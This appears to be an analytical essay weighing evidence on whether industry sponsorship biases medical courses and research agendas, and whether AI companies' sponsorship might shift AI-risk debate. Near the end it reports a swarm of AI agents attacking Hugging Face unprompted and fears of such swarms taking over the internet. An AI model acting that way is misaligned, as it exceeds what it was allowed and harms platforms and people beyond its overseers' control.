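These are the most dramatic figures in this literature, and the use of pharmacy records is a strength. But Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues (2017), in *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, judged the study to be at high risk of confounding, meaning that something other than the symposia could have caused the increases. The study didn't account for advertisements, journal articles or visits from sales representatives. Only ten doctors attended each symposium, while the pharmacy records covered a hospital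 with 1,006 beds, so nobody knows how much of the increase came from the doctors who attended. And because the company supplied the holiday and the lectures together, the study can't separate the effect of the gift from the effect of the teaching.

Spurling and colleagues describe a smaller study that did not involve a holiday. In 1990, an academic who was also a pharmaceutical executive gave a talk on Lyme disease to trainee doctors at a US hospital. Spingarn, Berlin and Strom later compared 22 trainees who had attended with 53 who had not. For mild Lyme disease, none of the attendees chose the appropriate oral antibiotics, compared with 21% of the others. But when the disease had affected the heart, attendees were much more likely to choose the sponsor's drug, which was the right treatment in that case.

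The talk therefore seems to have pushed doctors towards one drug whether or not the patient needed it. This is a more believable account of commercial influence than one in which sponsors only spread error. Anyone who studies one drug for one use could therefore find that sponsorship improves care or harms it, depending on the use they pick. But the trainees had chosen whether to attend, and the result for mild disease depends on the answers of about 11 people.

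### What the larger reviews add

Spurling and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of how information from drug companies relates to prescribing. Eight examined how often doctors prescribed a drug after attending sponsored meetings. Five, including the studies by Bowman and Pearle and by Orlowski and Wateska, found more prescribing. The other three found no significant relationship, and the reviewers counted none as finding less prescribing.

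That consistency is weaker evidence than it appears, because studies that share a flaw can all err in the same direction. Doctors who already prescribe a company's drug may be more likely to receive or accept its invitations. Journals may also prefer positive results. In the review, 66% of the studies that measured one relationship found a significant association, but in studies that measured several, only 43% of the results were significant. Spurling and colleagues suspected that some single-result studies had gone unpublished because they found no significant association.

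The review also left out courses that companies funded through unrestricted grants, which give the company no formal say in the content. It therefore provides little evidence about the form of sponsorship that defenders consider safest.

Brax and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of doctors' contacts with drug companies, including sales visits, free samples, meals and sponsored education. Fifteen consistently linked these contacts with inappropriately increased prescribing, worse prescribing or higher costs, and the other four had mixed results. The reviewers could combine data from six studies, which gave a pooled odds ratio of 2.52 (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 3.50).

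An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, 22.3% of physicians prescribed diltiazem to new patients more often than competing drugs before the diltiazem course, and 33.9% did afterwards. The odds rose from 0.29 to 0.51, an odds ratio of about 1.8.

The figure of 2.52 is a poor estimate of the effect of sponsored courses, because only two of the six studies dealt with education. One was Bowman and Pearle's, which Brax and colleagues rated as having a high risk of bias. In the other, at a Cleveland hospital, doctors who had taken a company's money to attend a symposium had 7.9 times the odds of asking the hospital to stock one of that company's drugs. The confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 55.6, so the real association could be very small or very large. Brax and colleagues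 found no difference between education and other kinds of contact, but with so few studies they would probably have missed all but a very large difference.

### The accreditor's reviews

In the United States, the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) accredits the organisations that provide doctors' courses. It commissioned Ronald Cervero and Jiang He of the University of Georgia to review the evidence on commercial support. The trade magazine MM+M (2008) reported that they found "no evidence to support or refute" the claim that such support biases accredited courses. *Is There a Relationship between Commercial Support and Bias* (Cervero and Gaines, 2014), also funded by ACCME, updated the review and reached the same conclusion.

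*Pharma and CME* (Fletcher, 2008) put commercial support for continuing medical education (CME) at about $1.5 billion in 2006, or 60% of CME's income. The share has since fallen to around a quarter, according to *Changes in U.S. medical school conflict of interest policies*.

Carlat argued that Cervero and He had drawn the wrong conclusion from their own sources. The pair had started with about 2,000 articles and kept ten. One was a review by Ashley Wazana, published in 2000, of 29 studies of doctors' contacts with industry. Wazana concluded that these contacts appeared to affect prescribing. Cervero and He replied that none of the 29 studies had measured what happened to patients, so nobody could tell whether the changes in prescribing were good or bad.

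Carlat objected that this changes the question. The ACCME had asked about bias, and a course can be biased without harming anyone. By the same reasoning, he wrote, the ACCME could accredit drug advertisements, since nobody has shown that they hurt patients either. He is right, because accreditation is meant to assure doctors that a course is unbiased, and looking for injured patients doesn't test that.

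Cervero and He might have made more of their better argument, which is that only two of Wazana's 29 studies, by Carlat's own count, dealt exclusively with accredited courses. The others may well show that companies influence doctors, but not that they do so through accredited education. Carlat greatly overstated the evidence of bias when he called it overwhelming. In a comment under his second post, he accepted that Bowman and Pearle's study had many flaws and claimed only that its findings "at least suggest" bias. That weaker claim is easy to defend, and it is enough to contradict a finding that there is no evidence of bias.

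In an interview quoted in Policy & Medicine's *ACCME CME Literature Review Demonstrates the Effectiveness of CME*, Cervero also said he would expect convincing evidence to show doctors writing more prescriptions for drugs from the company that supported the course, and that nothing had documented this. Bowman and Pearle had reported such an increase in 1988. Cervero and He knew of their study but gave it little weight, partly because some of the practices that might explain the increases were no longer allowed.

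Carlat accepted that point as far as it concerned sales representatives at the course itself. But he replied that representatives could still visit participants afterwards, that grateful doctors could favour the sponsor, and that in 1988 accredited courses were already supposed to be free of bias.

The two sides also disagreed about whether better evidence was possible. Cervero and Gaines called for rigorous studies. Carlat thought that a decisive trial would never happen, because no ethics board would let researchers assign doctors to industry courses to count their patients' heart attacks. But researchers could test for bias with far less risk to patients by assigning doctors to sponsored or independent courses on equally good drugs and comparing their prescriptions.

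### What audiences noticed

Defenders of commercial support relied heavily on evaluation forms. Steven Kawczak and William Carey analysed forms from 346 educational activities at the Cleveland Clinic, a large academic medical centre. The activities had 95,429 participants in 2007, about 70% of whom completed the forms. Policy & Medicine's *Cleveland Clinic Study of CME Bias Found No Evidence of Difference* reports that 98% of respondents considered an activity satisfactorily free of commercial bias when it had no commercial support, compared with 98.5% when it had one sponsor and 98.3% when it had several.

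*Commercial influence and learner-perceived bias in continuing medical education* (Steinman, Boscardin and colleagues, 2010) found much the same at another university. It covered 213 live courses, 46 of which got at least half their money from companies. At the median course, 97% of respondents reported no commercial bias, and reported bias did not vary with the level of company support.

*Low Rates of Reporting Commercial Bias by Physicians*, a much larger study of online courses, did find a difference. Of more than a million physicians who completed an evaluation, 0.84% reported bias in courses with commercial support and 0.48% in courses without it. The rate was low in both groups but 75% higher with support. The sponsored courses may have differed in other ways, so support was not necessarily the reason.

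All these studies measure perceived bias, and audiences probably miss much of the actual bias. A doctor at the nifedipine course Bowman studied would have heard favourable statements about the drug that may well have been accurate. The bias became visible only when Bowman compared the course with one that had a different sponsor, and hardly anyone attends both. The doctors in Orlowski and Wateska's study expected the trips to have no effect on them, but their hospital's use of both drugs then rose sharply. Steinman himself told American Medical News (2010) that there might have been bias that "participants just couldn't see".

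Doctors are far more suspicious of sponsorship in general than of the course they have just attended. *Clinician attitudes about commercial support of continuing medical education* (Tabas, Boscardin and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 770 physicians and other health professionals who attended continuing medical education courses. Nearly 90% thought commercial support created a potential for bias, as Krupa (2011) reported in *Industry-supported CME offers potential for bias, study says*, but only 15% wanted to abolish that support. In Jordan, 81% of the doctors surveyed for *The effect of pharmaceutical companies’ marketing mix strategies on physicians prescribing practices* agreed that company-sponsored courses affected doctors' prescribing.

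Neither these general opinions nor the evaluation forms settle whether there was bias. The forms do show that sponsored courses at these institutions were not blatant advertisements, because more than 2% or 3% of a medical audience would surely have complained if speakers had openly promoted the sponsor's products.

### Courses since 2004

The ACCME tightened its standards in 2004, so most studies that measured content or prescribing describe courses under older rules. Nobody seems to have repeated Bowman's comparison of what speakers say since the rules changed. A few studies cover prescribing in more recent years, but none is a clean test of accredited courses.

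In a 2010 and 2011 survey of 160 German doctors, which Brax and colleagues include in their review, doctors who never attended sponsored events wrote 1.05 prescriptions per patient for patented brands, compared with 1.27 among those who did attend. Generic drugs made up 83% of their prescriptions, against 76% for the others. But only 11.5% of the doctors approached took part, and the researchers did not adjust for other differences between the groups. Doctors who distrust drug companies might both avoid their events and prefer generics, so the difference could appear even if the events had no effect.

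Another study in the same review covered 2,444 Massachusetts physicians who prescribed cholesterol-lowering statins in 2011. Those who had received company payments for educational training prescribed brand-name statins 4.8% more. The researchers found no such association for other types of payment, such as meals. This study comes closer to the question, but it measured payments for training rather than attendance at sponsored accredited courses.

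A newer review, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, searched for studies up to February 2025 and found ten, all from the United States, containing 44 comparisons. In 38, doctors who received payments from industry or had other contact with it prescribed more painkillers or accounted for more spending on opioids. The other six tested restrictions on marketing, and all pointed towards less prescribing. However, the comparisons cover industry contacts in general, and these counts don't show how large the effects were.

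Both sides in 2008 were too confident, given how little direct evidence there was. Fletcher, who had chaired a conference on the future of medical education, wrote that evidence "shows that commercial support distorts what doctors learn". *How Much Influence Does Drug Industry Have on CME?*, an article in Psychiatric News, quoted Karen Overstreet, a former president of a trade association for companies that produce medical courses, as saying that the rules at the time left "no opportunity for sponsors to influence CME content". The older studies make it likely that some sponsored courses favoured the sponsor's drug and that doctors then prescribed more of it. They can't show how common this was, and their results may not hold for courses under the modern rules. Overstreet's claim describes what the rules require, but the university guidelines in Bowman's study also required an absence of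 bias.

The best modern data on prescribing concern free meals. The economists Matthew Grennan, Ashley Swanson and colleagues studied 15,000 cardiologists and estimated that meals from a company increased prescribing of its branded statin by 73%, according to Penn LDI's *Why Your Doctor Shouldn’t Accept That Sandwich*. A meal usually comes with a sales pitch, so an accredited course with independent speakers may well have a smaller effect.

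A small effect could still repay the sponsor. Colleen Carey and colleagues found that drug companies' payments to doctors raised the companies' revenue without improving prescribing, though they found no clear evidence that patients were harmed. Medical Xpress' *After free lunch* (2020) quotes one of the researchers as saying that, for many drugs, a company would break even if the doctor prescribed the drug one extra time in the following year. A questionnaire like Bowman and Pearle's would be very unlikely to detect such a small change.

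## How sponsors in health changed which questions were asked

Sponsors can also influence doctors through the choice of subject. Most studies of prescribing could not detect this because they took each course's subject as given. Other research, much of it on tobacco and food companies, examines the subjects themselves and is the closest medicine comes to a test of whether sponsors shift a field's agenda.

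Some of this research uses a company's own documents to show that it wanted to change what people discussed. Other studies find that sponsored work covers different topics from other work. Neither finding proves that sponsorship changed the topics, because a company can try to change an agenda and fail, or pay for work that researchers would have done anyway. To demonstrate cause, a study would have to show that the topics would have been different without the money.

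### The scoping review

A 2018 scoping review (a survey of what research exists on a question) by Alice Fabbri and colleagues found 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects research topics. The review covered three databases up to September 2017, and the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises it. Nineteen of the studies compared topics by sponsor and showed that companies favour questions about products, processes or activities they can sell. The other 17 did not make this comparison. Seven analysed internal company documents and ten asked researchers about their experiences.

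Makers of drugs and medical devices tend to fund research on products that could earn a lot. Food companies typically fund research on single nutrients instead of whole diets, because they can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it. Lisa Bero said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) that research funded by the gambling industry tends to emphasise the psychological and genetic traits of people with gambling addictions. That emphasis affects the framing as well as the topic, because it attributes the harm to the gambler rather than the game.

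The 19 studies measure association. Drug companies can be expected to study drugs, so the more important question is how their funding affects research on other topics. Public funders might leave drugs to the companies and spend their own money on prevention, which could keep the field as a whole fairly balanced. Or researchers might move to the topics companies fund and bring public money with them, much as in Holman and Bruner's simulation. Comparing sponsored and unsponsored projects cannot show which of these happens. Scholars disagree about the overall effect, and Testoni and colleagues cite several who argue that commercialisation has not significantly skewed academic agendas.

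Bero also co-wrote several of the main studies of obesity and tobacco research, so there have been fewer independent checks than the number of papers suggests. The overlap is no reason to doubt the studies' results.

### Company documents and researchers' accounts

The seven studies of internal documents covered the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. Companies in these industries promoted research that would support their policy positions and protect them from lawsuits. They also used conferences, committees and joint projects to spread their research agendas among people outside their industries.

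Three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, as Bero recounts in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, and in 1992 it removed second-hand smoke from its mission statement. Between 1989 and 1993 it awarded $11.2 million to projects reviewed by a scientific board, 70% of which examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It awarded another $4.0 million to projects reviewed by tobacco executives. Almost two-thirds of these concerned second-hand smoke, but most of those measured how much smoke people were exposed to rather than its effects on their health. Data from three of them later appeared at government hearings on smoking restrictions.

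Bero thinks the scientifically reviewed projects diverted attention from tobacco. They may have, but an independent institute for indoor air would also study many pollutants, and nobody has worked out how much of its work would have been on tobacco. The workshop proceedings report Bero as saying that none of the reviewed projects focused on second-hand smoke, which is hard to reconcile with the 70% figure. The executives' own choices are more revealing. They wanted more research on second-hand smoke, but only on exposure. Anyone who only counted how often the subject came up would have missed this restriction and concluded that the executives were confronting the problem.

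The evidence of intent is much clearer. Notes from a 1988 meeting of the British tobacco industry describe a plan to set up teams of scientists around the world, with American lawyers, "to keep the controversy alive".

The ten studies of researchers' experiences are harder to interpret. Researchers who took industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses, but those already moving that way may have been more likely to attract the money. People's opinions about industry's proper role also tended to match whether they accepted its funding. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* quotes two researchers who thought it "somewhat surprising", given what was known about other industries, that nobody had yet measured the alcohol industry's possible influence.

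### Diet and exercise in obesity research

Obesity is a good subject for this kind of study because its possible causes point to different remedies. If people gain weight because they move too little, the remedy is exercise, but if sugary drinks are to blame, governments might tax them.

*Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues, 2017) classified 213 randomised trials of nutrition interventions for obesity. Two-thirds of the trials sponsored by the food industry manipulated specific nutrients. But trials of whole diets were rare regardless of sponsor. There were only two (0.9%), so food companies cannot be the only reason for the neglect.

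The trials also differed in how often they addressed dietary behaviours, such as skipping meals or eating away from home. Fabbri and colleagues report that 33.1% of industry-funded trials did so, compared with 66.9% of the others, a statistically significant difference. But the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so they may instead be each group's share of all the trials on dietary behaviours. The size of the gap would then depend on how many trials industry funded overall.

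In a companion paper with the same main title, *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and Bero (2017) examined 121 cohort studies, which follow people over time without assigning them a diet. They found no statistically significant differences in topic between industry-funded studies and the others, contrary to what they had expected.

The result is weak evidence that sponsors had no effect, because only ten of the studies disclosed food-industry money. Fabbri and colleagues added six whose authors had disclosed ties to the industry, and compared these 16 with 96 others. Suppose that half the studies in a field cover some topic. With groups of 16 and 96, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about

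2.8 × √(0.25/16 + 0.25/96) ≈ 0.38,

or 38 percentage points. (As before, the 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84.) The results for foods and nutrients did lean the expected way. Foods were the focus of 52% of the studies without industry ties but only 31% of those with them, and the overall comparison fell right at the usual threshold for significance. There was no sign of a difference on highly processed foods or dietary behaviours.

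The small number of sponsored studies also limits how much they could have changed the agenda directly. If 8.3% of a field's studies have industry money, those studies cannot have moved any topic's share by more than 8.3 percentage points, and even that would require them all to be on one topic that nobody else studied. The true effect could be larger if many authors hid their funding, or if sponsored studies changed what other researchers chose to work on.

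Comparing nutrition studies could also miss the main effect, because a company that wants people to think less about diet may not fund nutrition research at all. Fabbri, Bero and a colleague therefore looked at the projects that food companies said they had funded. They found that 40% concerned physical activity and 10% highly processed food. Only Coca-Cola and the Mars Center for Cocoa Health Science had published enough detail to analyse, according to the University of Sydney, so the percentages cover just those two sponsors.

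A Spanish study looked at health organisations that Coca-Cola funded between 2010 and 2016. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 70% of the articles those organisations published suited the company's marketing by focusing on inactivity instead of sugar as a risk factor for obesity. Like the 40% figure, the 70% has no comparison group.

Company records may also be incomplete. Coca-Cola published lists naming 218 researchers it had funded. In *Coca-Cola*, Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018) set out to check these lists against papers published between 2008 and 2016 that declared Coca-Cola funding. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that investigators have shown such company databases to be incomplete.

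### Symposia on second-hand smoke

Tobacco companies sponsored scientific meetings as well as research. Eleven symposia on second-hand smoke produced collections of articles, published between 1965 and 1993 as books or special issues of medical journals. None of the collections were peer reviewed. The tobacco industry or its affiliates sponsored six of the symposia, two of them without explicit acknowledgment.

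*Sponsored Symposia on Environmental Tobacco-Smoke* (Bero, Galbraith and Rennie, 1994) compared all 297 symposium articles with a random sample of 100 journal articles on the same subject.

| | Symposium articles | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed the health effects of second-hand smoke | 22% | 49% |
| Agreed with the industry that it is not harmful | 46% | 20% |
| Had an author affiliated with the tobacco industry | 35% | 6% |
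| Disclosed the source of funding | 22% | 60% |
| Reviewed earlier research | 41% | 10% |

The first row is the most relevant to agendas. Fewer than a quarter of the symposium articles on second-hand smoke assessed its health effects. The share was 27 percentage points higher in journals, a far larger difference than chance would produce in samples of this size.

The second row, on conclusions, also suggests that organisers could influence them by choosing who writes. If every author with industry ties agreed with the industry, the share of agreement among the remaining articles would be (46 − 35) / 65, or 17%, in symposiums and (20 − 6) / 94, or 15%, in journals. On that assumption, nearly all of the difference between symposiums and journals came from who wrote the articles, and did not require changing independent authors' minds.

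The assumption is too simple to be exactly right, but later work makes it plausible. Bero describes a study of 106 review articles on second-hand smoke, in which the only factor associated with finding the smoke harmless was an author's affiliation with the tobacco industry. Whether an article was peer reviewed made no detectable difference to its conclusion.

The 1994 study compared symposia with journals, though, rather than sponsored symposia with unsponsored ones. Its symposium percentages include articles from five symposia, out of eleven, that had no identified industry sponsor. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the kind of article people write for a symposium. But if the unsponsored symposia were fairly balanced, the sponsored ones must have been more one-sided than the table indicates. Comparing the two groups of symposia would have been a much better way to judge the effect of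 sponsorship.

Poor research is a separate problem. *Scientific quality of original research articles on environmental tobacco smoke* (Barnes and Bero, 1997) compared 68 symposium articles with 68 from peer-reviewed journals. Two reviewers scored the quality of each article without knowing the hypotheses or seeing identifying details. The symposium articles scored lower, even after adjustment for study design, topic, conclusion and acknowledged funding. Quality was not associated with either acknowledged funding or the article's conclusion.

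Poor quality therefore seems to have been linked to the lack of peer review, regardless of who paid. The finding about funding is less certain because it relies on authors acknowledging their funders, and most symposium articles in the earlier study disclosed no source. Even so, it suggests that a conference could reject every badly conducted study and still have a programme that avoided the health effects.

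*Tobacco industry efforts at discrediting scientific knowledge of environmental tobacco smoke* (2001) reports that the industry built networks of sympathetic scientists, gave its lawyers a large role in choosing what to study, and used symposia it organised to publish research without peer review. It concludes from the companies' documents that this was a deliberate strategy.

There is also a reasonable case that sponsorship caused some articles to be written. A symposium that a tobacco company organised would probably not have taken place without the company, even if the company did not dictate what the articles said. The effect of sponsorship on the wider debate is much less certain. Two official American reports concluded in 1986 that second-hand smoke causes disease, and the US Environmental Protection Agency classified it as a human carcinogen in 1992. The companies failed to prevent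 that consensus, but they may have delayed action on it, because they could cite the symposium articles to policymakers as if they were ordinary peer-reviewed research.

### Coca-Cola's conferences

The emails between Coca-Cola and researchers about the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health come closer to showing how a sponsor affects a meeting that others organise. Gary Ruskin co-wrote both studies of the company's conferences and works for U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning group that obtained the documents through public records requests, but the evidence is in the documents themselves, which the studies quote at length.

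Wood and colleagues checked the company's suggestions against the congress programmes. Before the 2012 congress, Rhona Applebaum of Coca-Cola encouraged Kenneth Fox to submit an abstract on changing behaviour and Steven Blair to submit one on energy balance, the relation between calories eaten and calories burned. At the congress, Fox spoke about motivating people to exercise. Blair spoke in a session the company sponsored, and said in his title that nobody would understand the obesity epidemic without better understanding "energy imbalance".

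This is good evidence that the programme matched the company's wishes. It is weaker evidence that the company changed what the speakers said, because both men were exercise researchers who might well have chosen those subjects anyway. The evidence of influence is stronger for the 90-minute session that the 2014 chairman agreed to hold as part of the sponsorship agreement. In his email, he described the sponsorship as a condition of the session going ahead, which comes close to showing that the sponsorship caused it to be held.

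That conclusion is hard to extend to the whole congress because there is no unsponsored congress to compare it with. In 2014 Applebaum wrote that Coca-Cola had been a major sponsor since the series began ten years earlier. It is also unclear what the congress would have looked like without the company's money, which came to about A$100,000 in 2012 and US$249,467 in 2014. With a smaller budget, the organisers might have dropped sessions that had nothing to do with Coca-Cola.

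In *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers*, Gunnarsson and colleagues read 11,488 pages of documents and identified 239 events to which the researchers in the emails had been invited. Coca-Cola had funded 158 of them, directly or indirectly. Of these, 38 concerned obesity in general, 34 physical activity, 21 nutrition, 12 collaboration between universities and companies, and 9 sweeteners. Only one was about taxing soft drinks. It was probably the private forum described in the documents, which business representatives hosted in Colombia on the harms of such a tax.

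Gunnarsson and colleagues did not compare these topics with those of the 81 events that Coca-Cola had not funded. The comparison would have been useful but rough, because the same researchers attended both kinds of event and the company may have influenced some of the events it did not fund in ways that do not appear in the emails. The proportion of sponsored events is not representative, because the records requests went to institutions whose researchers were already known to work with industry or had acknowledged corporate funding.

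The study is more informative about how Coca-Cola paid. The company paid the organisers of 28 events, funded 70 through third parties and paid speakers directly at 60. A rule that covered only payments to organisers would have missed most of these events. None of the conference programmes the researchers found online disclosed the payments to speakers.

Some sponsors paid for a direct say in the programme. Coca-Cola paid $30,000 to be keynote sponsor of the 2015 National Physical Activity Plan Congress and in return selected a keynote speaker. Organisers also approached the company. A member of The Obesity Society wrote to Coca-Cola that the society had asked its members to "reach out to industry" for funding, and the company agreed to cover the expenses of selected researchers.

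Other attempts apparently came to nothing. Applebaum tried to arrange for two researchers to speak at an American Academy of Pediatrics conference in 2014, but Gunnarsson and colleagues could not find them in the programme. The International Life Sciences Institute, a non-profit founded by a former Coca-Cola executive, invited a London researcher to speak on food additives, "subject to us getting Coke to pay", but the researcher declined. Gunnarsson and colleagues state that they did not observe whether attempts to influence conference agendas succeeded. Their study therefore documents the company's intent across a wide range of events and its clear success in a few cases.

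Emails are poor evidence of which subjects organisers quietly avoid, but Gunnarsson and colleagues cite a Brazilian conference that reportedly cancelled a debate on childhood obesity for fear of putting off sponsors.

### Family doctors' accounts

Drug companies can choose a subject that helps their product without mentioning the product. Larkin, Pericin and colleagues interviewed 21 Irish family doctors and one trainee in 2020 for *GPs’ perceptions of their relationship with the pharmaceutical industry* (2021). The doctors said that talks at company-run events were often on a topic related to the medicine or device the company was presenting there. To illustrate how such meetings work, one doctor gave the hypothetical example of a company that sells vitamin D supplements and brings in a hospital specialist, who can explain why vitamin D matters without ever naming the brand.

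Companies also sometimes tried to influence what was discussed in the small groups in which Irish doctors organise their own education. One doctor said companies set the agenda, or tried to, at "less mature" groups, for example by offering to bring a respiratory physician from a hospital. Most of the doctors said their own groups would not allow this, and one said their group had "complete control over content and speaker".

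That may be true. The interviews show that companies offered topics and speakers, but they are weak evidence of how often the offers worked, because doctors have an obvious reason to think their own group is independent. The sample may also have included unusually wary doctors, since Larkin and colleagues recruited through their professional contacts and participants' suggestions, and seven of the 22 doctors refused to see sales representatives at their practices. A better test would be to compare a few years of the groups' programmes with the products their sponsors sold.

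## Whether the medical evidence applies to AI companies

The health studies concern companies that sell drugs, cigarettes and soft drinks. Applying their results to AI takes an argument by analogy, with four premises:

1. AI companies gain or lose according to which risks get attention.
2. Their money can reach the agendas of conferences that discuss those risks.
3. Sponsors in health who met both conditions shifted agendas.
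4. No difference between the two fields blocks the inference.

If all four premises were true, sponsorship by AI companies would probably shift agendas too. However, the evidence from health supports only a weak version of the third. Coca-Cola bought individual sessions and tobacco companies organised whole symposia, but nobody has measured how much either changed the wider debate.

The famous cases are also a poor guide to how often sponsors shift research agendas. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) lists other industries that hid research or shifted blame, such as car makers that pointed to the behaviour of drivers and pedestrians. There is no matching list of sponsors that had the same motive and opportunity but left the agenda alone. Some sponsors have shifted agendas, so AI companies could too, but we can't tell from the medical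 evidence how likely that is.

Research on social media is a closer comparison than medical research, because some of the same companies now develop AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, collaboration or employment. The researchers sorted the papers into five topics. In three of them (mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks), the share with industry ties was about what they expected. Ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation, and uncommon in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves.

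This pattern would suit a company that would rather blame its users than its design. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot definitively show that industry money redirected anyone's research. The papers on platform dynamics used more terms about network structure, so perhaps modellers who needed little from the companies wrote them. None of the ties in the study was conference sponsorship.

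### Which risks suit AI companies

AI companies have a stake in which risks people discuss, since lawmakers and customers respond to that discussion. The companies' critics disagree about which risks the companies want discussed.

Some people think companies favor risks that engineers can fix. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that corporate AI research concentrates on work done before release, such as testing and alignment, and gives less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. It attributes this to the profit motive. A simpler explanation is that companies can study their own unreleased models and outsiders usually can't. The risks a company studies may also differ from the ones it wants others to discuss. Jaźwińska's article for CITP gives a hypothetical example of how this preference could spread, in which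 a company funds only those privacy researchers who accept its definition of privacy.

Others think companies prefer to talk about distant catastrophe because it draws attention away from harms they are already causing. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, makes this argument. The best evidence is the timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, several technology executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. Earlier lists of AI risks from the US government and the European Commission had not included the collapse of society. In a speech that September, the Commission's president repeated the words of a warning from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and praised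 voluntary rules. A few months later she pushed to weaken the Act.

But ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, so politicians might have started to worry about catastrophe whatever the executives said. The final Act also placed extra duties on the developers of the most capable models, which they are unlikely to have wanted if their warnings were meant as a diversion. And a company that warns that its product could kill everyone invites governments to ban it. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks, and takes this as a sign of how new the strategy is. If AI companies are using this strategy, the tobacco and sugar studies are weak evidence that it works, because the record in health contains no precedent for it.

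A third group of critics expects companies to blame the people who misuse their products. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Facebook argued in a study that users were more responsible than its algorithm for political polarisation. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels and prompts to discourage users from sharing false content. The equivalent for AI companies would be to concentrate on misuse by criminals and terrorists. These examples are good evidence about social media companies, but critics are guessing when they extend them to AI developers.

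Finally, companies might want no discussion of catastrophe at all, because it invites regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares arguments against regulating AI with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which cast doubt on risks and insisted that there was not yet enough evidence to act. Talking about catastrophe does hurt companies politically. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that American lawmakers and White House advisers had come to see AI leaders as a liability. One senator complained to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about his "panic-inducing commentary". But the complaint also shows that Amodei had not avoided the subject.

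Each account predicts a different conference programme.

| What companies prefer | What a sponsored programme should gain | What it should lose |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with a technical fix | Alignment methods, testing, software that corrects bias | Liability, bans, arguments against building a system |
| Distant catastrophe | Loss of control, human extinction | Discrimination, surveillance, working conditions |
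| Misuse by others | Cyberattacks, bioterrorism, fraud | Harm from a product's normal use |
| No talk of catastrophe | Benefits of AI, doubts about the evidence of risk | Loss of control, proposals to slow development |

The accounts' predictions overlap. A paper on how to train a model to accept being shut down proposes a technical fix for a possible catastrophe, so a rise in such papers would fit two of the accounts. The two accounts of catastrophe predict opposite changes in discussion of loss of control, so a critic willing to use either can explain any programme. Critics should commit to one account before they look at the results.

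### The 2026 calls to slow AI development

Statements by company leaders and staff in 2026 offer a partial test. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement supporting efforts to pace AI development. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list posted by akrolsmir (2026), lists 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

In September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly and to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to build better AI, and slower AI development (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared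 limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

These statements are evidence against the idea that AI companies want no talk of catastrophe. Their leaders raised the subject again five weeks after Curi reported how much it annoyed Washington. The statements also fit poorly with the idea that the companies blame other people, because the leaders worried mainly about their own systems. Amodei's chief example was a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei also didn't treat the problem as purely technical, since he wanted governments to have the power to block training and releases.

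The remaining account, based on distant catastrophe, fits only in part. Loss of control dominated the statements, but Amodei saw the danger as near. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Kayser-Bril also thinks such talk is meant to escape regulation, whereas Amodei was asking to be regulated.

VandeHei and Allen accept the warnings, writing that "maybe we should believe them". Some evidence supports them. Anthropic postponed releases and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, which is a real disadvantage in a race, though not a huge one. Of the July signatories, 267 were anonymous and so could gain no personal credit from signing. The named signatories from Anthropic are weaker evidence of independence because they were agreeing with their boss, Amodei, who had also signed.

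David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Safety rules impose fixed costs, which Sacks argued large laboratories can absorb and small developers can't. A $10 million compliance bill would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but the entire revenue of one that takes in $10 million. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September Sacks had suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which set off the new calls for reform, was "orchestrated". His argument about fixed costs doesn't depend on that suggestion and is stronger without it.

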